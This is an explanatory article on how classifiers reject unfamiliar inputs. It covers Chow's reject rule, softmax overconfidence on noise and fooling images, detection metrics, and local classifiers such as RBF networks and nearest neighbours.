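# Rejection by lack of data: how classifiers can decline inputs unlike anything they were trained on

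## What it means for a classifier to decline an input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a digit reader sorts small images into the ten digits, and a mail filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. Engineers fit the program to a training set of labelled examples. It then assigns a class from the list to every input, including inputs that belong to none of the classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. An ordinary classifier labels each selfie as some dish. Inputs like these are null inputs, also called negative, unknown or rubbish-class inputs in the literature.

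A classifier with a reject option can also return no class and leave the input to a person or a fallback. It may do this for two reasons. Rejection by ambiguity applies when two or more known classes fit the input about equally well, as when a digit reader receives a handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7. Rejection by lack of data, a phrase that Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik used in 1992, applies when the training set held little or nothing near the input, so there is no basis for any answer. An example is a photograph of a shoe sent to the digit reader. A neural network's usual confidence measure is designed to respond to ambiguity but not to missing data.

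### From scores to a decision

A neural network with K classes computes K numbers, its logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest value, here 0.67, is the softmax confidence, and the simplest reject option declines the input when this confidence is below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes any model with a reject option as a pair of functions, a predictor that outputs a class and a rejector that determines whether to accept that output. A higher threshold should lead to fewer errors among the accepted inputs, but also to more rejections.

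Softmax has no output for "none of these". Its outputs must sum to one across the known classes, so any probability that one class loses goes to the others. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same output as 2, 1 and 0. Even if very low logits for every class indicated that the input fitted all of them badly, the output would not show it. With three classes, softmax can still give each a probability of one third, but a good classifier also gives that output when an input is equally likely to belong to any of the three.

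Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, makes the same complaint about class probabilities in general, since probabilities that sum to one over the known classes leave no room for an unknown class. Dalitz argues that adding a class labelled "unknown" is not enough, because nobody knows how the unknown inputs are distributed and their distribution cannot be estimated from the training data. Designers who do add such an output, called a null class, have to find examples for it.

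### Chow's rule

The theory of when to reject goes back to C. K. Chow, who first treated the problem in 1957 and gave the general result in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule uses the posterior of each class, which is the probability that the input belongs to that class, given what the input looks like. The classifier rejects the input when every posterior is below 1 − t, where t is a chosen number between 0 and 1. With t = 0.1, it answers only if some class has a posterior of at least 90 percent.

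The right t depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of β, and a correct answer has no loss. If the largest posterior is P, naming that class has an expected loss of 1 − P, while rejecting has a loss of β. Rejecting is therefore better exactly when P is below 1 − β, which is Chow's rule with t = β. For example, if the loss from a human check is a tenth of the loss from an error, the classifier should reject every input whose largest posterior is below 90 percent.

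Chow reached the same answer through the error rate e(t) and the reject rate r(t), both as shares of all inputs. As Dalitz sets it out, the two satisfy

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds − t·r(t)

Differentiating gives e′(t) = −t·r′(t). The total loss e(t) + β·r(t) then has slope (β − t)·r′(t), which is zero at t = β. The relation between e and r also gives the error rate from the reject rates alone, which can be measured without labels.

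With M classes, the largest posterior is always at least 1/M, so Chow's rule rejects nothing when t is above 1 − 1/M. With two classes, this means rejection is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half that of an error. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs than Chow's, provided that the posteriors are exact and the list of classes is complete. Dalitz reports a finding by Fumera and colleagues that a separate threshold for each class can do better when the posteriors are estimated from data. Chow assumed that the list of classes was complete, in which case doubt between known classes is the only reason to reject an input.

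### Two classes on a line

A small example shows how much hangs on the complete list. Suppose inputs are single numbers and two classes occur equally often. One is Gaussian (bell-shaped) around −1 and the other around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-odds in favour of the right-hand class, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two posteriors, are

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8x

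A classifier that always answers, with its decision boundary at zero, misclassifies 2.3 percent of inputs. Chow's rule with t = 0.1 rejects inputs between about −0.27 and +0.27, which make up 6.8 percent of the total. This reduces errors to about 0.5 percent of all inputs, a worthwhile trade under the assumed penalties for errors and rejections. A cruder rule, by comparison, ignores posteriors and rejects any input more than three standard deviations from both class centres.

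| Input x | Posterior of the right-hand class | Distance to nearest centre | Chow's rule, t = 0.1 | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 standard deviations | reject | accept |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 10 | 1, to within about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 18 standard deviations | accept | reject |

Familiar inputs do land at x = 0, which is only two standard deviations from either centre, but the posterior there is split evenly between the classes. At x = 10 the log-odds are 80, so the posterior probability of one class is almost 1, even though there is practically no chance of either class producing such a value.

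The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule divides the density of one class at x by the total density at x, which cancels any factor the two classes share, so the posterior does not reflect that both densities are tiny. The posterior is conditional on the input belonging to one of the known classes. If 10 came from one of these two, it almost certainly came from the right-hand one, but the posterior does not measure whether it came from either. More careful training on the same two classes would not help, because a network with logits 4x and −4x already computes the exact posterior here, and its softmax confidence at x = 10 is as high as the table shows.

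### Ambiguity and distance

Dubuisson and Masson drew the distinction explicitly in 1993. According to Dalitz, they called Chow's kind of rejection the ambiguity reject and added a distance reject, for an input so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to none of the classes. They measured this distance as the mean distance from the input to its k nearest training examples. The measure has no natural scale, so someone has to choose the cut-off for each problem. A threshold on posteriors may also reject some distant inputs, but Dalitz regards this as a "mere random side effect".

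In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call distance rejection "novelty rejection" and trace it and ambiguity rejection to different causes. Ambiguity often remains however much data is added, because the classes overlap in the measured features or because the family of models is too simple for the true boundary (a straight line for a curved boundary, for example). Novel inputs come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, changes in the world since training, or people who construct inputs to mislead the classifier. Much of the neural network literature describes the same contrast as one between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the model or its parameters.

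The difference between ambiguity and novelty also affects where a rejector can be placed. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier. It uses only the input and its similarity to the training data, so designers typically use it only to reject novel inputs. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can reject ambiguous inputs, but its performance depends on the quality of the confidence score. The third design builds rejection into the classifier as an extra output and trains the two together.

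Conformal prediction distinguishes both kinds of rejection in one procedure. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one. For each candidate label, it computes a p-value, which is the share of examples at least as strange as the new input would be if it had that label. It keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply it to problems with two classes, where they accept a set of one label and treat a set of two as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

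On the line above, let strangeness be the distance from a class's centre, with a thousand examples and ε = 0.01. At x = 0, between 4 and 5 percent of examples are at least as strange as the input, so both labels stay in the set. At x = 10, only the input itself is that strange, so the p-value is 1/1000 for either label and the set is empty. The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability 1 − ε, but only if every ordering of the old and new examples is equally probable. Null inputs violate that condition, so the guarantee does not cover them.

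### How researchers score a detector

A detector of null inputs consists of a score and a threshold. Here, higher scores mean more familiar inputs. Researchers usually report two metrics that don't require choosing a threshold by hand.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen null input. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of null inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, so lower is better.

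Twenty familiar inputs and ten null ones make 200 pairs of one familiar and one null input. If eight null inputs score below every familiar input and two score above them all, the familiar input scores higher in 160 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar inputs also accepts the two high-scoring null inputs, so FPR95 is 20 percent. If instead six null inputs score below every familiar input and four score above ten familiar inputs and below the other ten, the familiar input still scores higher in 160 pairs and the AUROC is still 0.80. But a threshold that accepts nineteen familiar inputs now accepts four null inputs, so FPR95 is 40 percent.

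Neither figure reflects how rare null inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 20 percent handles 10,000 inputs, 100 of them null. It rejects 80 of the null inputs and 495 familiar ones, so 86 percent of its rejections are false alarms. For cases where the two groups differ greatly in size, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions.

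Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments also show how a network can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs while its confidence score still helps separate them from familiar ones. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random Gaussian noise. The average softmax confidence on the noise was 91 percent, which is absurd as a probability. The AUROC was still 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across image datasets and network designs, while a score insensitive to unfamiliar inputs would be expected to get 0.5. The argument from the formula therefore establishes that softmax confidence need not fall on inputs unlike the training data, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does fall in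 trained networks.

A high AUROC does not rule out mistakes that a person would find strange. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The AUROC was 0.97, but some garments still had very low uncertainty and some malformed digits had high uncertainty.

### Novelty, open sets and distributions

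Several research communities studied null inputs separately, so their terms overlap but don't quite match. Novelty detection, one of the older terms, means detecting whether an input is new, with no need to tell the known classes apart. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limit the term to cases with a single known class, whereas Yang and colleagues allow several.

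In open-set recognition, a classifier trains on K of N classes and is then tested on all N. It has to both label the K correctly and flag the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that Yang and colleagues date to 2017, usually involves the same two tasks. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The two fields differ mostly by convention. An open-set test splits one dataset, for example into six known digits and four unknown ones. An OOD test brings in a different dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra null examples, which OOD researchers permit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead distinguishes the fields by subject matter, reserving "open-set" for new classes within the same domain. It also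 treats selective classification, which manages doubtful predictions on in-distribution inputs, as a separate problem.

The word "distribution" is also ambiguous, because a distribution can shift in two ways. A semantic shift introduces new classes, while a covariate shift changes the appearance of existing ones. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. A drawing may lie far from all the training data, and a distance rule may reject it, but it still shows a dog and so is not a null input. Most OOD research targets semantic shift.

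The terminology is still changing. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted papers at leading venues that used vision-language models, which match images to text, and found none on open-set recognition. They concluded that OOD detection had absorbed it. Outside that line of work, *SmoothOperator* (2026) still uses the older term for new classes that share most of their visual features with the known ones.

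Miyai and colleagues also note that the definition of an OOD input has changed. For a model such as CLIP, which was trained on a vast number of captioned images, an OOD input is one that matches none of the class names the user has typed in. CLIP's training data may include thousands of pictures of what the input shows, so an input can be OOD for the task without any lack of training data.

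## Null inputs and how classifiers are tested on them

Null inputs can be defined by what they show or by how little training data lies near them. Researchers have to choose between these definitions because a picture can match none of a classifier's classes and still resemble thousands of its training images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines a "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. According to the paper, a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class should put every output near zero for these inputs, and a softmax classifier should spread its probability almost evenly across the classes.

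Most later work defines out-of-distribution inputs by their class labels. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, counts only semantic shift, the arrival of new classes, as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, this does not cover noise, which has no class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a definition that does cover noise, in which an image is null if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background.

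Rejection by lack of data declines inputs with low density, meaning that the process that produced the training data seldom produces anything like them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such an input does not necessarily mean the distribution has changed. It may be a rare but genuine member of a known class.

### Where the definitions disagree

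| Input | A person's judgement | Class labels | Training data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise sent to a digit reader | null | null | none |
| The letter O sent to a digit reader | a zero | null | plenty |
| A cartoon dog sent to a classifier of dog and cat photographs | a dog | not null | little |
| A Galápagos fur seal sent to an ImageNet classifier | null to a zoologist, a sea lion to most people | null | plenty |

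Some handwritten Os are identical to zeros, so a detector that uses only the pixels cannot reject the letter and accept the digit. Photographs of fur seals are a fairer test for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The collection has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, and the two animals differ visibly.

Class labels can also make it unclear whether an image is null. The ImageNet class for orangutans lists both the general word and the Latin name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first but not the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude such images from their test set. They also discuss a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The bat belongs to no ImageNet class but the oranges do, so by their rule the picture is not null.

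Someone who wants a classifier to give the correct class or decline needs the label definition of a null input. Rejecting inputs that have no training data nearby helps them only to the extent that inputs from unseen classes fall in those empty regions and inputs from known classes do not.

### Ten thousand samples of noise

Pure noise, at least, is a null input under all the definitions. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images the size of a 28-by-28 MNIST digit, drawing each of the 784 pixel values independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They fed these images to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 1,000 noise samples in 3,072 dimensions.

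| Classifier | Training set | Error rate | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no mistakes |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and applies softmax directly to weighted sums of the pixels. Its result of 59.8 percent shows that the failure can occur without hidden layers.

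Independent sigmoids allow a network to give every class a low probability at once, which softmax cannot do. They helped, but on 68 percent of samples at least one of the ten outputs still exceeded 0.5, which counted as an error. If each output had exceeded 0.5 on half of the samples, independently of the others, the error rate would have been 99.9 percent. The lower observed rate means that the outputs were usually below 0.5.

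The false positives were concentrated in a few classes. The MNIST softmax network labelled 45.3 percent of its false positives as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7 percent were labelled as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Standard Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so this skew must come from the networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to these networks' nearly linear response to their inputs. A weighted sum grows with the size of the input, and so do the gaps between logits. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. A network can therefore confidently label an input far from the training data just because the input's values are large. The outputs of an RBF network instead shrink as the input gets farther from the training data.

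### What the 0 percent shows

The RBF network's perfect score is weak evidence for local classifiers, because this noise lies so far from any digit that almost any distance rule would reject it. The norm of an input is its distance from the origin, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Each of the 784 noise values has an average square of 1, so a sample's norm is close to √784 = 28, and nearly all of the 10,000 samples have norms between 25 and 31. MNIST pixels run from 0 for blank to 1 for full ink, with few values in between. A typical digit has about as much ink as 85 fully inked pixels, so its norm is about √85, or 9.

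The distance from a noise sample to a typical digit is then about √(784 + 85), or 29.5. Two typical digits are at most √(85 + 85), or 13, apart, because pixel values are never negative. Any cut-off between these distances separates the noise from the digits. An even cruder rule, which uses no information about the shapes of digits, rejects every input with a norm above 20. It also makes no errors on the noise, and it accepts practically every real digit, since a norm of 20 requires at least 400 inked pixels, more than half of the image.

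A blank image is harder to reject than noise. An RBF unit centred on a typical digit might have a response that falls to 0.5 at a distance of 10. It would easily reject the noise, which is 29.5 from the centre, where the response is about 0.002. But a blank image is only about 9 from the centre, where the response is 0.55, which is an error by the standard of the Gaussian test. A narrower unit would reject the blank image, but it would also reject more of the real digits.

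The test also lacks a figure for how many real digits the RBF network accepts at the same threshold. Its average confidence on clean digits was only 60.6 percent, so a threshold of 0.5 may have rejected many of them. A classifier that never gave any class more than 0.5 would also score 0 percent. The result supports only the narrower claim that large pixel values alone do not make an RBF network confident.

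The CIFAR-10 noise was about twice as large as a typical image, instead of three times, because the preprocessed photographs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The convolutional network still failed on 93.4 percent of the noise inputs.

### Noise within the range of real images

About two thirds of the values in the MNIST test lie outside the valid range for image files, 0 to 1. Later researchers mostly keep noise within this range. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) draws each colour value from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clips it to the valid range. Clipping sets about 31 percent of the values to exactly 0 and another 31 percent to exactly 1, so the images look like high-contrast static.

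The choice of noise can reverse the result for a single network. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) shuffled the pixels of training images or drew uniform noise, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. An ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 46 percent on these images, and the AUROC was 0.998. They then scaled up unblurred uniform noise until the confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor was only 1.5, which raises the norm from about 16 to 24, still below the Gaussian samples' norm of 28. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, 98.7 percent still received a confidence above 95 percent. Out-of-range pixels therefore don't fully explain the failures of 2014.

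Hein and colleagues also prove a result about ReLU networks, whose units output zero for a negative sum and leave a positive one unchanged. Under a mild condition, the network's confidence on almost any input approaches 100 percent as the input is scaled up without limit. Networks often behave better on less artificial inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess available without any input. If the classes are balanced, that guess gives each class equal probability, so a confidence threshold rejects the input. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns unlimited scaling and pixel values have a limit.

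### Images optimised to fool

Tests on random noise measure how often a classifier fails on one kind of input, while fooling images show whether someone who searches for a failure can find one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each class, mutates one of them at random and runs the result through the network. If the network gives the new image a higher confidence for some class than the stored one, the new image replaces it. One version of the search mutated pixels directly, and the other evolved small networks that turn pixel coordinates into colours, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

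Both versions produced unrecognisable images that an MNIST network classified as each of the digits with 99.99 percent confidence. They were less successful against AlexNet, an influential early network trained on ImageNet. Direct mutation reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99 percent or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. The team also used the network's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output, to make mostly unrecognisable images that it classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

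Nguyen and colleagues explain the patterned images by noting that training rewards a network only for learning features that separate one class from the others, so red stitching on a white background can be enough for the label "baseball". The network can also assign a class a far larger region of input space than the training examples occupy. They suggest that a model could discount such labels if it also estimated the probability of the input itself, which is the low-density criterion.

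Some of the images in Nguyen and colleagues' study are doubtful as null inputs. The study acknowledges that several, including those labelled chain-link fence, bagel and monarch butterfly, resemble their class once the viewer knows the label. A person's verdict on these images therefore depends on whether they have been told what to look for.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, and attributed the geometric structure of the images to the search method. They instead drew a Gaussian sample and moved it one step in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, this produced the chosen class in 75.3 percent of attempts on average. The rate ranged from 24.7 percent for airplanes to 100 percent for trucks, even though no unmodified noise had been misclassified as a truck. A class that never appears in a noise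 test may therefore still be easy to imitate.

### Other datasets and closely related classes

Photographs from another dataset are the most common null inputs in research. One would expect them to be harder to reject than noise, because they contain edges, shading and objects, and closely related classes to be harder still. When Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks using softmax confidence, the results followed that order on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

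| Training set | Null inputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blurred noise | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 0.996 | 0.3% |
| MNIST | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.972 | 12.1% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.872 | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.858 | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, other everyday classes | 0.856 | 71.5% |
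| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 0.827 | 81.8% |

Letters are the hardest inputs for the digit reader to reject, and noise is trivial. Noise is the hardest for the photograph classifier, which also finds house numbers harder to reject than CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100's pictures are much closer to its training set. How similar an input looks to the training images is therefore a poor guide to this classifier's confidence.

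The two ends of the range are usually called near-OOD and far-OOD. *COOkeD* describes near-OOD images as differing from the training set only in their classes, and far-OOD images as also differing in appearance. A detector can therefore reject a far-OOD image for its style alone, but it can't rely on style when the new class is closely related to a known one. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs that is given an image of a wolf.

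Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set of 64 such unknown classes for ImageNet, called NINCO, and checked all 5,879 images by hand, because many older test sets contain objects from known classes. The detector with the best average performance combined a vision transformer with a distance rule on its internal features. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it accepted 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions, and 91 percent of the cat-faced spiders, which it confused with barn spiders. It also accepted many images from classes that most people can tell apart from the known ones, including 84 percent of the donuts (confused with bagels) and 73 percent of the chicken quesadillas (confused with burritos). The fur seals can be recognised, since a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet with a fur seal class labelled 92 percent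 of them correctly. The detector's own network had also been pretrained on that larger collection before it learned the 1,000 classes, yet the distance rule still accepted nearly all the fur seals.

### Whether recent networks still fail

The 2014 error rates come from small, outdated networks, and some detectors now reject noise. Noise is still a standard test, and *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) includes Gaussian noise among its null inputs for both CIFAR and ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10 percent of the images in it. Softmax confidence rejected every plain black, white and grey image on two recent designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. The distance rule that did best on natural photographs accepted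 all of these plain images on ConvNeXt. That rule and two related methods each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks.

These failures matter in practice because a covered lens or a broken camera produces such images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) explain that plain images cause little activity in a network, so their feature vectors are small, and in many networks small feature vectors get low distances whatever the image shows. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length makes the rule more reliable on simple noise.

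Fooling images still work on every network tested. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments and found that direct mutation had mainly needed more time. When it was allowed 50,000 trials per class, AlexNet's median confidence in the resulting images rose from 25.89 to 99.91 percent. They then tried a much simpler search. It starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the confidence in the chosen class.

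| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

The gap between median and mean for AlexNet and ResNet-50 shows that fooling images were harder to make for some classes. The newest design, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool, and retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images gave little protection. The results support most of what Goodfellow and colleagues claimed about elaborate search. Even on ImageNet, fooling images can be found without a pattern generator, though the search still takes thousands of trials without access to gradients.

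The same weakness appears in models that match images by similarity instead of choosing from a fixed list. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, applied the method to CLIP, with a white canvas and an ImageNet class name as the target. The untouched canvas had an average similarity of 0.18 to the target captions, against 0.27 for real photographs of the class, so a threshold between the two would reject it. Changing about 0.3 percent of the colour values raised the average to 0.33. Out of 1,000 captions, the intended one was the best match for 94.1 percent of the canvases. The same number of random changes left the results near chance, so the effect comes from the search, not the blankness. Canvases optimised for BiomedCLIP, a medical version, matched radiology reports better than the reports' own images did, at 0.51 against 0.41. However,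 these canvases are specific to one model, and image transformations can weaken their effect.

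## The case for local classifiers: radial basis functions and nearest neighbours

Training examples constrain a classifier's output only near those examples. Elsewhere, the output depends on the type of function the designer chose. A weighted sum keeps growing with distance, while a bell-shaped curve falls towards zero. Supporters of local classifiers conclude that designers should choose a function that favours no class where there are no data. Such a classifier doesn't need training examples of inputs to reject, which matters because nobody can list everything a digit reader might receive. Its behaviour far from the data also follows from its formula, so designers can prove how it will treat inputs that no test set includes.

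Hein and colleagues treat low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. They proved that RBF networks meet this requirement and that a large family of ordinary networks does not. Engineers had applied the same idea about 25 years earlier to reading postal codes and monitoring chemical plants.

### Local learning for digits

Bottou and Vapnik (1992), in *Local Learning Algorithms*, studied classifiers that base each answer on the training examples near the input. Most learning methods instead fit a single global model to all the training data, as Atkeson (1997) explains in a survey of local methods. Local classifiers include radial basis function (RBF) networks and the k-nearest-neighbour method (kNN), which takes a vote among the k training examples closest to the input. Such classifiers are well suited to rejection by lack of data, because they base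 their answers only on nearby examples.

Bottou and Vapnik also wanted better accuracy. Their laboratory, AT&T Bell Laboratories, read digits with a family of convolutional networks called LeNet, which did poorly on rare, atypical digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, attributes this to the network having too much capacity where training examples were sparse and too little where they were plentiful. Capacity here means freedom to fit complicated boundaries.

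The remedy was to fit a new classifier for every test digit. The system that LeCun and colleagues tested runs the digit through a network called LeNet 4 and takes the 50 values in its second-to-last layer. It then finds the k training digits with the closest values, fits a linear classifier to those alone, uses it to classify the test digit and discards it. A penalty on large weights limits the classifier's capacity, while k determines how local it is. The analysis by Bottou and Vapnik suggests that none of kNN, RBF networks or nonlocal classifiers strikes the best balance between capacity and locality. Vapnik and Bottou later gave the theory in *Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation*, where the goal is a low expected error around a chosen point instead of over all inputs. Such guarantees depend on the number of examples, so they are weak in neighbourhoods that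 contain few.

Bottou and Vapnik reported significant improvements in both error rate and rejection. Bottou writes in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the error rate on the laboratory's postal-code digits was 3.3 percent, better than any earlier system there. Three months later a colleague, Patrice Simard, reached 2.5 percent with another method based on nearest neighbours. The test set had only 2,007 digits, so these rates correspond to about 66 and 50 errors. Automatic segmentation had damaged about 40 of the test digits, some beyond recognition.

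On the larger MNIST collection, the local classifier had the same error rate as LeNet 4 alone, but it was better at choosing which digits to decline. LeCun and colleagues measured rejection by the share of test digits a classifier had to decline to bring its error rate on the rest down to 0.5 percent.

| Classifier | Error with no rejection | Digits declined to reach 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on pixels | 2.4% | 8.1% |
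| kNN with Simard's tangent distance | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| kNN on LeNet 4 features | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Local linear classifier on LeNet 4 features | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The local step reduced the number of declined digits from 180 to 140 in 10,000. Locality alone was no advantage, since kNN on raw pixels had to decline 810, and the best result came from combining three nonlocal networks. Every image in this test was a digit, so the figures measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones and are only indirect evidence about null inputs. LeCun and colleagues recommended training the network to reject stray pieces of ink, which are null inputs.

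Bottou and Vapnik's procedure also needs an extra check, on how far the input is from its k nearest training examples, before it can reject by lack of data. Every input has k nearest examples, however distant they are, and the procedure will fit a linear classifier to them.

### Nearest neighbours and distance

An ordinary kNN vote has the same weakness. Its confidence in a class is the share of the k neighbours that belong to that class. In the example of two classes on a line, centred at −1 and +1, the nearest neighbours of x = 10 probably all belong to the right-hand class, which then gets 100 percent of the vote. Giving closer neighbours more weight does not help, because the weighted votes are still divided by their total.

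Dubuisson and Masson's distance rule instead uses the mean of the distances d from the input x to its k nearest training examples y₁, …, y_k,

g(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, y_k)]

and rejects the input if g(x) is above a cut-off. The rule is local only if k is small. If k includes the whole training set and the distances are squared, the average equals the squared distance to the overall mean plus a constant. On the line, the overall mean is 0, in the gap between the classes. The average squared distance is 1.25 there and 2.25 at either class centre, so the rule would treat the gap as the most familiar place of all.

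A single cut-off also ignores differences in how tightly the training examples are packed. Tax and Duin therefore divided the distance from the input to its nearest training example by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour. Dalitz reports that this ratio failed to detect outliers in their first experiments and later worked on one dataset, but only with very few examples per class. The ratio can be misleadingly large when two training examples are nearly identical. If they are 0.01 apart, an input at a distance of 1 from them gets a ratio of about 100, even if distances of 1 are normal in that region.

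Dalitz also describes a confidence measure due to Dasarathy, 1 − d₁/d₂, where d₁ is the distance from the input to the nearest example of the leading class and d₂ is the distance to the nearest example of any other class. With one stored example at each class centre on the line, the confidence is 1 at x = 1, 0.5 at x = 3 and 0.18 at x = 10, because d₁/d₂ approaches 1 as the input moves away. The confidence is 0 at x = 0, where the two classes are equally close. A threshold on this score can reject both ambiguous and distant inputs, but the score does not distinguish between them.

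Dalitz used two historic prints to test a rejection method based on kNN confidence measures. The method worked well for broken and touching characters but was less reliable for noise.

### How an RBF network's outputs vanish

An RBF network includes distance in its formula. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a stored centre, ‖x − x_l‖ is its distance from the input x, α_kl is the weight that connects it to class k, and γ determines how quickly the response fades with distance. Hein and colleagues place a centre on every training example, while many practical networks use fewer centres, each representing a cluster.

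If the nearest centre is at distance r from x, every exponential is at most exp(−γr²), so |f_k(x)| is at most exp(−γr²) times the sum of the absolute weights for class k. Training fixes that sum, and the exponential shrinks quickly as r grows. With γ = 1, it is 0.018 at a distance of 2 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. All the scores therefore approach zero, whatever the weights.

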